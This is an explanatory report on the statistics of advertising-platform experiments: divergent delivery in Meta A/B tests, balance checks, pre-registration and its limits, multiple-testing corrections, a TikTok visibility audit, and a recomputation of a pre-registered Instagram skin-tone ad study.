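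Two of the reviewers, Yann Cornil and David Hardisty, explain the consequence in *Facebook is constantly experimenting on consumers* (2025), an article from their business school, UBC Sauder. An ad that attracts many clicks may just have reached a small group of people who love it, and a firm that redesigns its products around that ad could put off everyone else. They add that the other big platforms, including TikTok, work similarly. The review covered Facebook and Google, so their claim about other platforms is an informed judgement rather than a finding.

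The review counted mislabelled studies, so some of the 133 may still have picked the better ad, but a reader can't tell which ones. Pre-registration would not solve this, because it limits the researcher's choices and here the platform chooses the audience. A researcher could pre-register a perfect plan for the college's test, follow it exactly and still report that the career ad is 80% better.

### The reply from Meta's researchers

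Burtch and colleagues wrote partly in answer to this criticism. Four of the five authors work for Meta. Three are regular employees who own shares in the company, and the fourth, Gordon Burtch, is a Boston University professor who works for Meta eight hours a week. The fifth, Brett Gordon, is a Northwestern University professor who also has a role at Amazon. Meta has an interest in the reputation of its testing tools, but nobody outside the company could have done the study, because it compares audiences on information that advertisers never see.

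Burtch and colleagues object to treating divergent delivery as a defect. An advertiser planning to advertise on Facebook wants to know how each ad will perform when Facebook's software chooses the viewers, and Meta designed the A/B test to answer that question. If Facebook will still show the career ad mostly to career changers after the test, the officer should run that ad, whether its success comes from the wording or the delivery.

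Braun and Schwartz (2025), in *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?*, tell advertisers to keep using A/B tests if they only want to predict which ad will do best on the same platform with the same settings. They warn against using the results to plan a poster campaign or test a psychological theory. Even that prediction depends on the algorithm staying the same between the test and the campaign, which an advertiser can't check.

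Researchers disagree mainly about whether a careful experimenter can make the two audiences alike. Braun and Schwartz wrote that any claim to guarantee balance through the settings was "at best, conjecture". An insider at a major platform had also told them that switching off divergent delivery for A/B tests would take two to three years of engineering. Burtch and colleagues set out to show that the right settings can remove most of the imbalance without any engineering.

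### How often do the audiences differ?

To compare characteristics with different units, Burtch and colleagues used the standardised mean difference, or SMD:

**SMD = (average in one group − average in the other) / standard deviation**

They treated an SMD beyond 0.2 in either direction as a meaningful imbalance. For gender, this is roughly the difference between a 50% female audience and a 60% female one.

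In 3,204 lift tests from the spring of 2025, only 0.16% of the standardised mean differences exceeded 0.2, and about 5% of the significance tests were positive at the 5% level, as expected by chance. This is strong evidence that the random split in lift tests works, and neither side disputes it.

Across 181,890 A/B tests, 22% of the SMDs exceeded 0.2 and 25% of the significance tests were positive. Many advertisers had deliberately given the two ads different audiences, objectives or budgets, so Meta didn't cause all of the imbalance. Small tests also inflate the 22%. Some had as few as 30 sampled impressions for each ad, and at that size chance alone would push about 44% of SMDs past 0.2. The 25% is better evidence of real imbalance, because a significance test takes sample size into account.

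Next, the researchers kept only the tests in which both ads had the same objective, target audience, budget and bidding. That left 46,912:

| Objective | Tests | SMDs beyond 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | 612 | 5.1% |
| Conversion | 8,173 | 14.4% |
| Leads | 1,227 | 22.9% |
| Engagement | 20,865 | 27.6% |
| Traffic | 16,035 | 28.8% |

Matching the settings did not by itself reduce the imbalance between groups. Averaged over all 46,912 tests, about 25% of standardised mean differences (SMDs) exceeded 0.2, slightly more than in the full sample. Imbalance depended on the campaign's objective and was lower in awareness campaigns, because predictions about who will act matter less there. Even so, 18% of the significance tests in awareness campaigns were positive, more than three times the rate expected by chance.

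### Twenty tests and a case study

Burtch and colleagues added two conditions to the awareness tests. Each ad had to be a single still image, with a different image in each cell, and the average viewer had to see it barely more than once. Only three of the original 181,890 tests qualified. The researchers detected no imbalance in those three, which covered about 360,000 people. A search of two more years of records found another 17 tests with similar results, although about 3% of the SMDs for Meta's 72 numbers exceeded 0.2.

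In eight of the 17 tests, the ads had significantly different click rates, which suggests that the audiences did not match only because the ads were too similar to matter.

Finally, Burtch deliberately used these settings in an experiment for a study of fundraising for women's health ventures. Five ads ran for four days, only on the Facebook news feed, with a limit of one impression per person per week. The test produced over 1.8 million impressions, with no detectable imbalance between any two ads.

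These results suggest that settings can help, but they fall well short of showing that a researcher who copies the settings can ignore delivery. The balance check in the fundraising experiment used a 1% sample, or around 3,600 impressions per ad, which would often miss a gender gap of less than about three percentage points. The 0.2 threshold is also generous. The Detroit gap between the police ads, which started this argument, is an SMD of about 0.1 and would have passed. Burtch and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold comes from a different field and may not suit advertising.

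Outside audits found skewed audiences even under awareness or reach objectives, both for the nearly invisible pictures from 2019 and for most of the job ads from 2021. Those tests are older and did not impose all of Burtch's conditions, but the most important difference is probably that they used ads the researchers expected to attract different people. Two pictures of the same shoe may well reach similar audiences under the strict settings, but an experimenter comparing a message aimed at women with one aimed at men shouldn't assume that those ads will too.

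An outside experimenter can check balance only on age and gender. Burtch and colleagues looked for a way to use these to detect imbalance in hidden characteristics. In the 612 awareness tests, hidden characteristics became more imbalanced than chance would produce once the largest t-statistic for gender or any age band passed 1.5. (A t-statistic can be read like the Z-score used for paired ads.) The researchers advise experimenters to make sure that no comparison exceeds this value, but add that passing this check doesn't guarantee balance.

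About 63% of perfectly balanced tests would fail this rule if its seven comparisons, one for gender and six for age, were independent. Age bands aren't quite independent, so the true figure will differ somewhat, but failures would still be common. Researchers could then select results by rerunning a test until it passes or by dropping the failures, so anyone who adopts the rule should decide beforehand what a failure will mean.

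Researchers have begun to follow this advice. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), a field study of how comments under social media posts affect readers, adopted and extended Burtch's settings and optimised for reach. It makes the appropriately modest claim that these settings reduce differences in delivery and allow more confidence in a causal interpretation.

### A third ad to separate the software from the viewers

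Pal and Susarla suggest that an experiment might be able to measure divergent delivery even if it can't be switched off. They add a third ad that looks like ad A to viewers but that the delivery software treats as ad B.

Write Y(A, S(B)) for the outcome when people see ad A but the platform delivers it as it would deliver ad B. The three arms are then:

| Arm | What viewers see | How the platform delivers it | Outcome |
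|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ad A | As ad A | Y(A, S(A)) |
| 2 | Ad A | As ad B | Y(A, S(B)) |
| 3 | Ad B | As ad B | Y(B, S(B)) |

An ordinary A/B test has only arms 1 and 3. With the second arm, the difference splits into two parts, where E stands for the average:

**Algorithm's effect = E[Y(A, S(B))] − E[Y(A, S(A))]** (arm 2 minus arm 1)

**Creative's effect = E[Y(B, S(B))] − E[Y(A, S(B))]** (arm 3 minus arm 2)

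**Total effect = E[Y(B, S(B))] − E[Y(A, S(A))]** (arm 3 minus arm 1)

The first two always add up to the third. The experiment changes delivery directly, so no regression is needed to hold the audience constant. The 2019 study used the same method with its faint pictures.

Pal and Susarla tried the design in a seven-day Meta campaign. Arm 1 was a generic ad. Arm 2 looked identical, but its metadata, the accompanying information that the software reads, contained a phrase aimed at women. Arm 3 also showed viewers the words "Women applicants encouraged". The outcome was the female share of impressions:

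| Arm | Impressions | To women | Female share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Generic | 33,621 | 11,595 | 34.49% |
| 2. Phrase in metadata only | 33,554 | 12,267 | 36.56% |
| 3. Phrase in metadata and ad | 33,860 | 12,141 | 35.86% |

Pal and Susarla report an algorithm effect of +2.07 percentage points, a creative effect of −0.68 and a total of +1.39. The raw counts give −0.70 and +1.37 for the last two. They conclude that about three-quarters of the movement came from the algorithm, and that a two-arm test would have understated the algorithm's effect by roughly a factor of two, though the factor is 1.5 by their own estimates.

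None of the three effects is statistically significant. The standard error of the algorithm's effect is 1.84 points, so the data are compatible with an effect anywhere from about −1.5 to +5.7 points. The simple formula for comparing two shares would have given a Z of 5.6, seemingly strong evidence of an effect. Pal and Susarla rejected that formula because the female share varied much more between days and times of day than it allows for. Their own method may be too cautious, since some of that variation probably affected all three arms together, and comparing the arms within each time slot would have removed it.

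The campaign also ran at a lower bid, where the signs reversed, with −0.83 for the algorithm and +4.08 for the creative. Those arms had only about 1,600 impressions in total, so the reversal means little, but it doesn't support the main result either.

### Do the assumptions hold?

The arithmetic works only under three assumptions. Pal and Susarla also tested it in a simulated auction where all three held, and it recovered the effect they had built in, though the live campaign is a harder case.

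1. **Chance decides who belongs to each arm.** The paper asserts this but doesn't explain how the campaign assigned users. If the three ads ran as ordinary ads in a shared auction, one person could have seen more than one of them.
2. **The arms differ only in the intended ways.** The first two ads looked identical on the screen, which is reassuring. The paper doesn't identify the metadata field, though, so another team would struggle to repeat the manipulation or confirm that viewers could never see it.
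3. **The platform delivers arm 2 as it delivers arm 3.** This is doubtful, because Meta's software can read an ad's visible text as well as its metadata. Arm 3 contained the phrase in both places and so gave the software a stronger signal. Early clicks could also have pushed the two arms apart.

The third assumption causes a deeper problem with this outcome, because the female share of impressions measures delivery. If the platform delivered arms 2 and 3 alike, their female shares would differ only by chance, and the creative's effect would be zero by definition. Pal and Susarla accept this, and suggest that the −0.68 may reflect clicks feeding back into delivery. If so, the estimate does not separate the creative's effect from the algorithm's, as the design was supposed to do.

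The design makes more sense for an outcome such as clicks, which depends on how viewers react. But the three arms received only about 24, 33 and 29 clicks, too few to tell them apart. Even for the female share, a campaign would need roughly six times as much data, or about six weeks at the same rate, to have a good chance of detecting a true effect of two percentage points.

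## What does pre-registration fix, and what does it leave open?

An auditor who runs paired ads to study delivery avoids the main problem with A/B tests, because the auditor is measuring the platform's choice of viewers. But the auditor could still look at the results before deciding which ads to run, when to stop or what to count. Pre-registration addresses this problem but does little about others.

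Suppose a researcher suspects that Meta shows ads for the college's bookkeeping course mostly to women and ads for its electrician's course mostly to men. The researcher plans to target both ads at the same people and compare who sees each one.

### What a researcher files, and where

OSF, run by the non-profit Center for Open Science, and AsPredicted are general registries. The most detailed OSF form studied in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* (Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues, 2020) has 26 questions on the hypotheses, sample size, stopping rule, variables, design and statistical analysis, including exclusions and missing data. AsPredicted has nine simple questions, according to ZBW's library guide *AsPredicted*, and turns the answers into a time-stamped PDF with its own web address. The American Economic Association runs a third registry, for randomised trials.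 It suits a lift test better than a paired-ad audit, because the platform picks the viewers in a paired-ad audit.

The time stamp proves that the plan existed by a certain date, but not that the data did not exist yet. According to OSF's *Registration and Preregistration FAQ's*, no moderator reviews a registration, and it goes through automatically after 48 hours if the researcher does nothing. The timing is easier to check in ad experiments, because the platform's report shows when each ad ran. If the researcher publishes that report, readers can compare the first day of delivery with the time stamp.

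OSF also lets researchers keep a plan private under an embargo of up to four years, according to its help page *Submit Your Draft Registration*. This suits a platform audit, since Meta could read a public plan and treat the test ads differently. But a researcher could also file two private plans with opposite predictions and later reveal only the correct one. This is easier on AsPredicted, which has no searchable directory of plans, than on OSF, where the embargo eventually ends.

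Researchers can usually amend a plan until they analyse the data, according to the Center for Open Science's *Answering your preregistration questions*. OSF time-stamps each update and highlights the changes. But an update can't replace files attached to the original registration, so an auditor who found a bug in an attached analysis script would have to post the corrected script separately and link to it.

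OSF is also phasing out projects, the part of the site that stores data and materials. According to the Center for Open Science's *OSF is Changing*, users cannot create new projects from November 16, 2026, and existing ones will become read-only after February 19, 2027. Registrations continue as before, but an auditor starting now has to store the ad images and delivery counts elsewhere, such as on Zenodo, and link them to the registered plan.

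A registered report goes further than a registration. A journal's reviewers assess the plan before the experiment starts, and if they approve it, the journal agrees to publish the result whatever it is. This removes much of the temptation to find something exciting. The format probably suits ad audits less well than laboratory studies, because review takes time and the platform may change its delivery system while the researcher waits.

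### The choices in an ad experiment

Before launch, the researcher picks the creatives, objective, audience, budget and duration. In earlier audits, changing the budget or objective was enough to alter who saw the ads.

The researcher faces more choices while the ads run. The dashboard updates in nearly real time, so the researcher can stop if the gap looks impressive and keep going if not. If Meta rejects one ad or delivers it very slowly, the researcher can rerun that ad alone, rerun the pair or drop the pair.

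When analyzing the data, the researcher can count impressions or reach. The baseline might be the partner ad, an even split or an estimate of who was online. The unit of analysis (what counts as one observation) might be a showing, a person, a whole run or a creative. The researcher also has to decide what to exclude, such as people of unknown gender, deliveries outside the target region and pairs with odd results.

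Even a few of these choices allow many different analyses. Suppose the researcher is undecided only about whether to use impressions or reach, use 24 or 48 hours, keep or drop people of unknown gender, and include or exclude pensioners. That gives 16 versions of one comparison, all of which would look reasonable in a paper. Maziarz's *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* describes a simulation by Simmons and colleagues in which freedom over just five such choices raised the chance of a false positive from 5% to over 60%.

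The decision to stop an experiment needs particular care, because basing it on interim results raises the chance of a false positive, even though watching the dashboard seems harmless. If there is no real gap and the researcher tests after each of five equal batches of viewers, stopping at the first significant result, that chance is about 14% instead of 5%.

### What twelve tests do to a 5% threshold

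Suppose Meta ignores the content of ads entirely, and a researcher runs twelve different pairs on twelve separate audiences. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one produces a false positive is

**1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46**

So a researcher who runs twelve pairs and publishes the best one has almost an even chance of reporting a skew that doesn't exist.

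The chance of at least one false positive is usually lower when the tests are correlated. Suppose the twelve tests are slightly different analyses of the same pair of ads. A fluke that makes one analysis significant will probably make most of the others significant too. If all twelve always agree, they amount to one test, and the chance of any false positive is 5%. The average number of false positives per study is 0.6 whether or not the tests are correlated, but with correlated tests they are concentrated in fewer studies.

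The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With twelve tests, each p-value must be below 0.0042, which keeps the overall risk at or below 5%. This strict rule makes real effects easier to miss.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is more lenient. It aims to limit the expected share of false findings among those a study reports, rather than the chance of reporting any. The researcher multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the second smallest by half that number, the third by a third of it, and so on. If a corrected value is larger than the next one, the researcher lowers it to match. For example, p-values of 0.007, 0.016 and 0.79 become 0.021, 0.024 and 0.79, so the first two remain significant at the 5% level.

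Both corrections depend on a complete count of the tests. A correction for the three pairs in a paper is too lenient if the researcher tested twelve. A registered plan supplies the count, provided the researcher reports every planned test, as OSF's guide *Preregistration* requires.

### How many people, and who counts as one?

A plan should say how large the experiment will be and why. For a comparison of two shares, a standard approximation is

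**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²**

Here n is the number of people each ad must reach, p is the group's overall share, and d is the smallest gap worth detecting. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold, and the 0.84 gives a four-in-five chance of detecting a true gap of size d.

If women are about half the audience and the smallest gap worth detecting is five percentage points, each ad must reach about 1,570 people. Detecting a three-point gap requires about 4,360 people per ad. A Bonferroni correction for twelve tests raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.87, so even a five-point gap requires about 2,750 people per ad.

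The 2024 education-ad audit reached at least 1,500 people per ad. The smallest gap that would have been significant in its one-sided test was around three points, but the audit would have missed a true gap of that size about half the time. Its sensitivity is therefore consistent with these figures.

The Z-score formula assumes that each observation is independent, but repeated impressions of the same person are not. If an ad appears twice to each of 1,500 people, the dashboard shows 3,000 impressions, but the second showing adds no information about the audience's gender. Treating all 3,000 as independent would inflate a Z-score of 1.5 to 2.1, making a non-significant result look significant.

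Statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect:

**Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ**

Here m is the number of observations per person and ρ measures how alike those observations are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Ana's gender is the same at each showing, so ρ is 1 and the design effect is 2. Dividing 3,000 by 2 gives the true sample size of 1,500.

Counting people instead of impressions solves this part of the problem. But the people who see an ad during one run have things in common. They were online at the same time, rival advertisers were bidding for them on the same day, and a few early clicks may have influenced whom Meta chose next. Pal and Susarla's three-ad result lost its apparent significance once they allowed for this kind of variation over time.

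A safer approach is to repeat the pair on several audiences and treat each run as one observation. Suppose the researcher runs the two course ads in ten separate regions, each ad reaches 1,500 people per region, and the true gap varies between regions with a standard deviation of two points. A simple test on the ten gaps would then detect an average gap of three points nearly nine times out of ten. The twenty ads would cost $400 at $20 each.

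Even this supports a conclusion only about these two ads. To draw a conclusion about bookkeeping ads in general, the researcher must treat the ad creative as the unit of analysis, because showing the same picture to a million people still provides evidence about only one picture.

### One TikTok dataset, two answers

Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, show how much the unit can matter. They asked whether TikTok was quietly limiting the audience of political videos based on the side each video took, a practice users call shadow banning. They chose 67 accounts on opposing sides of three topics: US immigration enforcement, Donald Trump, and Israel and Palestine. For most of April 2026, they recorded the public counts on these accounts' videos every hour, producing 556,946 observations of 2,753 videos.

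The researchers froze their analysis plan before running any statistical test. The plan specified nine comparisons, covering three topics and three outcomes (views per follower, reactions per view and a measure of velocity). The unit of analysis was the account, because the researchers had selected accounts and assigned each one to a side. They set aside April 3–15 for discovery and April 16–28 for confirmation, and planned a Benjamini–Hochberg correction within each outcome.

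They then analysed the data both ways. When they treated every hourly reading of every video as independent, the gap in views between pro-Israel and pro-Palestinian content had a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴⁶. When they reduced each account to a single number, the p-value was 0.81. The Trump comparison was also highly significant in the first analysis and not significant in the second.

Hourly readings of the same video are nearly identical (ρ = 0.98). The videos on the three topics had about 184 readings each, so the design effect is 1 + 183 × 0.98, or about 180. Dividing the 173,050 readings by 180 gives the equivalent of about 960 independent videos, and these came from only a few dozen accounts. If one popular account happens to be pro-Israel, all the hourly readings of its videos push the result in the same direction.

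Ibrahim and Girmay confirmed this by randomly reassigning the political sides 3,000 times, so that any remaining difference was due to chance. The account-level test gave false positives 4% of the time, close to the intended 5%, while the test on hourly readings gave them 95% of the time. Treating each video as independent also produced too many false positives, though fewer than the hourly readings did.

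The significance of the one difference they did find depended on the choice of correction. Videos critical of Trump and videos supporting Palestine drew more reactions per view, with corrected p-values of 0.025 and 0.021. Correcting across all nine comparisons instead would have given 0.073 and 0.064, which would not count as significant. Both corrections are defensible, so without a plan a sceptic could suspect the researchers of picking the one that gave a significant result.

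The audit has weaknesses that the plan can't remove. The main comparisons involved just 31 and 25 accounts, so the audit could rule out only quite large differences in views. For example, it could easily have missed a difference where a random account from one side had more views per follower than a random account from the other side 70% of the time. The two time windows used almost the same accounts, so the second window shows that the result was stable over time but not that it would hold for other accounts.

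Ibrahim and Girmay also say they froze the plan before testing, which is a weaker guarantee than freezing it before collecting the data. They promise to release the plan, but the paper doesn't link to a public copy, so readers can't yet check what it contained.

### The trial runs that nobody sees

A researcher could try fifteen pairs of ads at $20 each, find one with a large gap, register a plan to test that pair, and then run it again. The time stamp would be genuine and the second run would follow the plan exactly.

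This can be legitimate, because the second run produces new data and a fluke in the first would probably not recur. Trial runs are also a sensible way to find out whether Meta will approve an ad or how many people $20 will reach. But readers should know that the pair was the most lopsided of fifteen, because otherwise they may assume that skew of that size is typical.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) addresses the same problem in experiments on language models, where a new trial can cost pennies and take seconds. Vaccaro's proposed registration form has a pilot history section where researchers must state how many versions of a prompt they tried, which models they tested and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. To show how much an unreported pilot history could conceal, Vaccaro tested whether an irrelevant number would influence language models' estimates,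 using 2,430 combinations of model, wording and other settings. Depending on the combination, the number had a strong effect, no effect or the reverse effect.

Horton and colleagues, economists whom Vaccaro quotes, saw little benefit in pre-registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that expense used to discourage researchers from searching for a good result, so cheap experiments need some other restraint.

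A year after an experiment, a researcher may remember only that there were about fifteen trial ads. A list of every ad in the account, exported from the dashboard and published with the results, is a much better record. The list would omit ads run from a second account, so disclosure still depends partly on the researcher's honesty.

### Do registered plans do their job?

Many plans are too vague to restrict researchers' choices. Bakker and colleagues scored 105 plans on OSF for how well they restricted 29 common choices, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (completely, with an explicit promise to do nothing else). The median was 0.81 for plans on a detailed form and 0.57 for plans on a looser one, and the best plan scored 1.47. Two people who independently counted the hypotheses in the same plan agreed only 14% of the time.

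The scoring was strict because it expected plans to rule out alternatives explicitly, which few people think to do. The plans also date from 2016 or earlier. Still, the detailed form tended to do best where it had a specific question about a choice. This suggests writing a form for ad experiments with a question about each of the choices listed above. A plan such as "We will compare the share of women in the two audiences" leaves almost all of them open.

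Researchers also depart from their plans without saying so. Maziarz cites a review finding that about half of preregistered psychology studies failed to report all their planned hypotheses. Readers can catch this only if they compare the plan with the paper.

Maziarz's own objection would apply even if every plan were perfect. Journals reward novel results, and results often depend on small details of design. Researchers can therefore choose a design they expect to give a publishable answer, register it and follow it faithfully, which Maziarz calls pre-hacking. For example, an ad auditor who wants a scandal could register ads for bodybuilding and cosmetics, already knowing they will produce one, and an auditor who wants to clear the platform could register two nearly identical ads for office jobs.

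Pre-registration can't prevent this, and Maziarz is right that it leaves the incentives unchanged. A plan can help a little if it includes a rule for choosing the ads, such as drawing twenty vacancies at random from a public job board. The result would then be evidence about job ads in general, not just the pair the auditor liked best.

Leading advocates of pre-registration have made incorrect statements about their own. Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues (2023), who included the executive director of the Center for Open Science, reported in *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* that new findings replicated well when researchers used rigorous methods, including pre-registration. *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024. Among their reasons in the *Retraction Note* (2024), the editors said that the measures and analyses behind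 the title's claim had not been pre-registered, although the paper had stated otherwise. They also found that the authors had chosen outcomes and analyses with knowledge of the data. All the authors agreed to the retraction because of the incorrect statements about pre-registration, but they disputed the other concerns.

The computer scientist Jessica Hullman reviewed the paper for the journal's investigation. In *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024), she writes that she looked for the pilot-study plans claimed in the paper and found only a handful. She adds that, before publication, reviewers had complained about missing details on the pilots.

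The public files helped critics show that the paper's account was wrong, which is a reason to keep such records. But the journal still published the paper, and the investigation took more than seven months. A claim of pre-registration means little until someone reads the plan. Ad auditors should therefore link each main result to the line of the plan that predicted it, and state which results have no such line.

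There is some evidence that registration helps. Vaccaro notes that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. This could partly be because careful researchers are more likely to register. Maziarz describes an analysis of economics experiments, which concluded that registration can reduce selective analysis if the analysis plan is detailed enough. Maziarz finds the evidence mixed overall and thinks the benefit depends on how strict the plan is, which seems fair.

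### When the platform changes the experiment

Outside auditors don't control the system they are testing. Meta may reject an ad halfway through, withdraw an objective or update its delivery model, and auditors can't foresee everything when they write their plan.

Some departures from a plan make a study better. If Meta stops one ad after five hours, comparing its audience with the audience the other ad reached in 24 hours would be worse than changing the plan. Readers need to know whether the researcher had seen the result before deciding to change it. The textbook chapter *Preregistration* recommends masked analysis, in which researchers inspect the data for problems while the outcome stays hidden. In an ad experiment, the person who handles problems can look at spending and total reach but leave the gender breakdown unopened until the end.

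A useful log entry might read:

> At 10:40 on May 14, Meta rejected the electrician ad in region 6 after it had run for five hours. We paused both ads at 10:55. We had seen spending and total reach, but not the gender breakdown. As the plan requires, we began rerunning both ads in a reserve region, region 11, on May 15. We will report the average gap with and without the five hours of data from region 6.

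An update to the delivery model is harder to handle, and the auditor may not know it happened. Both ads in a pair run at the same time, so each comparison remains fair, but results from before and after the update may come from different systems. The auditor should report the two sets of results separately as well as together. If the plan had no rule for this, the separate results are exploratory.

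Bakker and colleagues pre-registered their own study and listed their departures from the plan. For example, one of the plans in their sample turned out to have been withdrawn, so they analysed 52 detailed plans instead of 53. They also labelled the analyses they added later.

### Following the plan to the wrong answer

A registered plan can still test the wrong quantity. This happened to Bakker and colleagues on one of their 29 items, about whether participants or experimenters knew who was getting which treatment. The looser form seemed to do much better than the detailed one. But the detailed form had a question about this, and many researchers answered that it didn't apply to their study and scored zero. Hardly anyone using the looser form mentioned the subject, so the scorers left the item out for those who didn't. The team followed its registered scoring rule and reported the result,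 but warned readers that it was misleading.

Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) give an example from social media in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten reposts can be almost 100% accurate, because hardly any posts get that many. A model that predicts the number of reposts explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher could register the first measure in advance, report the result honestly, and still greatly overestimate how predictable reposts are.

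The TikTok audit has a similar difficulty, because views per follower depend on both what TikTok promotes and what people choose to watch. Ibrahim and Girmay acknowledge that only TikTok's internal records could separate the two. A registered A/B test of which wording persuades more people has the same flaw because of divergent delivery, in which the platform shows each version to a different mix of users.

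A plan should first state which number the researchers will use to answer their question. They would use reach to find out how many women hear about a course, and the gap between two ads with the same targeting to find out whether Meta's choice of viewers depends on the course.

### A plan for an ad audit

Here is how the researcher might fill in a plan for the two course ads:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
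| Question | Does Meta deliver the two courses to different shares of women when the targeting is the same? |
| Prediction | The bookkeeping ad will reach a larger share of women than the electrician ad. |
| Creatives | Same layout, colours and link, with no people. Only the name of the course differs. Both files are attached. |
| Audience | Everyone aged 18 or over in ten separate regions, with two more in reserve. |
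| Settings | Traffic objective, automatic bidding, $20 per ad. |
| Timing | Both ads start together after approval and run for 24 hours. |
| Measure | Women as a share of the people reached. Impressions are a secondary measure. |
| Baseline | The other ad in the same region. |
| Unit and test | One gap per region. A two-sided t-test on the ten gaps at the 5% level. |
| Sample size | Ten regions and about 1,500 people per ad, to detect an average gap of three points. |
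| Stopping | No early stopping or extensions. Nobody opens the gender breakdown until the last run ends. |
| Rejected or slow ads | If Meta rejects an ad, or it reaches fewer than 1,000 people, rerun both ads once in a reserve region. Report the failed run. If the reserves run out, analyse the regions that remain. |
| Exclusions | People whose gender Meta doesn't report. State how many there were for each ad. |
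| Other tests | One main test, so no correction. Results by age are exploratory. |
| Trial runs | Number, dates, creatives and results of all earlier ads, with the account's full list of ads. |
| Platform changes | Log the date, what happened, what the team had seen and what it did. Report results before and after the change. |
| Limits of the conclusion | A gap would show that delivery differed between these two ads. It would not show why, or whether other courses would give the same result. |

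## What does a pre-registered ad experiment look like from start to finish?

The plan for the two college courses is invented, but Sehgal and Svirsky describe a real pre-registered experiment in *Race Discrimination in Internet Advertising*. They bought 24 Instagram ads, on a total budget of about $440, to find out whether pictures of people with darker skin get fewer likes. They published enough of their counts for a reader to redo almost every calculation.

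The registered result holds up well. However, the abstract relies on two other numbers that are much weaker, a cost penalty for darker skin and the share of spending that Meta's budget tool gave to lighter skin.

The paper includes an OSF address for the plan, data and code. As of December 2026, the plan does not turn up in a search, so readers depend on the researchers' account of it. The researchers identify the primary outcome they registered and three later runs they did not register. They don't give the plan's date or explain what it required for exclusions, ads that reached too few people, or combining results from different pictures.

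### Twenty-four wedding photographs

The ads promoted wedding photographers. For each set of pictures, Sehgal and Svirsky ran four ads: a picture of a light-skinned couple, a similar picture of a dark-skinned couple, and a close crop of each. They included the crops because the two full pictures might differ in lighting, contrast or pose as well as skin colour. Cropping removed details such as flowers and made skin a larger part of the image. If viewers penalise darker skin, cropping should help the light-skin picture more than the dark-skin one.

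The registered primary outcome was

**Gap = (cropped light − full light) − (cropped dark − full dark)**

Each term is a like rate, meaning likes divided by people reached. A positive gap indicates a penalty for darker skin. The subtraction removes any advantage that one photograph has both before and after cropping, such as a better pose, but not an advantage that appears only in the close-up.

The experiment used six sets of pictures. Two sets showed different models in the same pose, two paired an original picture with a copy whose skin was darkened in Photoshop, and two paired an original with a lightened copy. Editing in both directions was a sensible precaution because, if viewers dislike edited photographs, the editing would hurt the dark-skin picture in two sets and the light-skin picture in two others.

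All 24 ads targeted the same audience, about 9.6 million American adults on Instagram interested in wedding photography. The researchers chose the engagement objective, which directs Meta to look for people likely to like, comment on or share an ad.

### How many viewers did it need?

In trial runs, reaching 1,000 people cost $15.86, so Sehgal and Svirsky budgeted $18.39 per ad to reach 1,160 people in 24 hours. That sample would give them an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference between two pictures. These figures imply a like rate of about 25%.

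The registered outcome needs more data than that because it combines four like rates, each of which adds noise. Detecting a five-point gap within one set would take about 2,320 viewers per ad. Pooling the six sets more than offsets the added noise. At the planned size, the pooled experiment could detect a gap of about 2.9 points if every viewer counts as an independent observation.

The ads reached 34,419 people, 24% more than planned, but very unevenly. One ad reached 474 people and another 2,887, and 13 of the 24 fell short of the planned 1,160. The researchers also took the expected effect size from the trial runs, but they don't report how many trial ads they ran or whether these included any of the final pictures.

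### Recomputing the registered result

Viewers liked the ads 7,530 times:

| | Full picture | Cropped picture | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light skin | 1,926 of 10,449 (18.4%) | 1,954 of 6,335 (30.8%) | +12.4 points |
| Dark skin | 1,915 of 10,446 (18.3%) | 1,735 of 7,189 (24.1%) | +5.8 points |

The gap is 12.4 − 5.8 = 6.6 points. If viewers are independent, the standard error is 0.94 points and the Z-score is about 7, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The result is easy to interpret because the two full pictures started out almost level.

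The regression in the paper gives 6.4 points. It includes 34,159 viewers, 260 fewer than the total, which is exactly the number whose gender Meta did not report. Dropping these people probably explains the difference. The exclusion is small and reasonable, but a reader can't tell whether the researchers planned it.

Sehgal and Svirsky write that they clustered the standard errors by the four combinations of skin tone and cropping, which allows for similarity among viewers in the same group. But the basic regression fits the average of each group exactly, so the errors within each group add up to zero, and the clustered standard error would be zero too. The published standard error of 0.9 points is about what the simple formula for independent observations gives, so the analysis seems to have treated the 34,159 people as independent instead.

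### Six pictures as six observations

A safer analysis treats each set of pictures, rather than each viewer, as one observation. This is possible because the paper includes the counts for every ad. The table is based on the assumption that the results list the sets in the same order as the description of the design.

| Picture set | How the pair was made | Change for light skin | Change for dark skin | Gap |
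|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torso | Different models | +13.1 | +0.7 | 12.4 |
| Holding flowers | Different models | +7.7 | −2.4 | 10.1 |
| Holding hands | Skin darkened | −1.6 | −12.7 | 11.1 |
| Keyhole dress | Skin darkened | +24.1 | +17.0 | 7.1 |
| Racerback dress | Skin lightened | +13.5 | +6.4 | 7.1 |
| V-back dress | Skin lightened | +14.9 | +10.8 | 4.2 |

The gap is positive in all six sets. If positive and negative gaps were equally likely, all six would have the same sign in an average of one in 32 experiments. The average gap is 8.7 points, and a t-test on the six values gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 11.9 points (p ≈ 0.001). The average exceeds the pooled gap of 6.6 points because the sets with the most viewers had smaller gaps.

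In the torso and holding-hands sets, the dark-skin picture had a clear lead before cropping, so part of the gap in those sets is the loss of that lead. But among the cropped pictures alone, the light-skin version did better in all six sets, by roughly 4 to 10 points. Dislike of edited photographs doesn't explain the results well, because the light-skin picture gained relative to its partner even in sets where it was the edited one.

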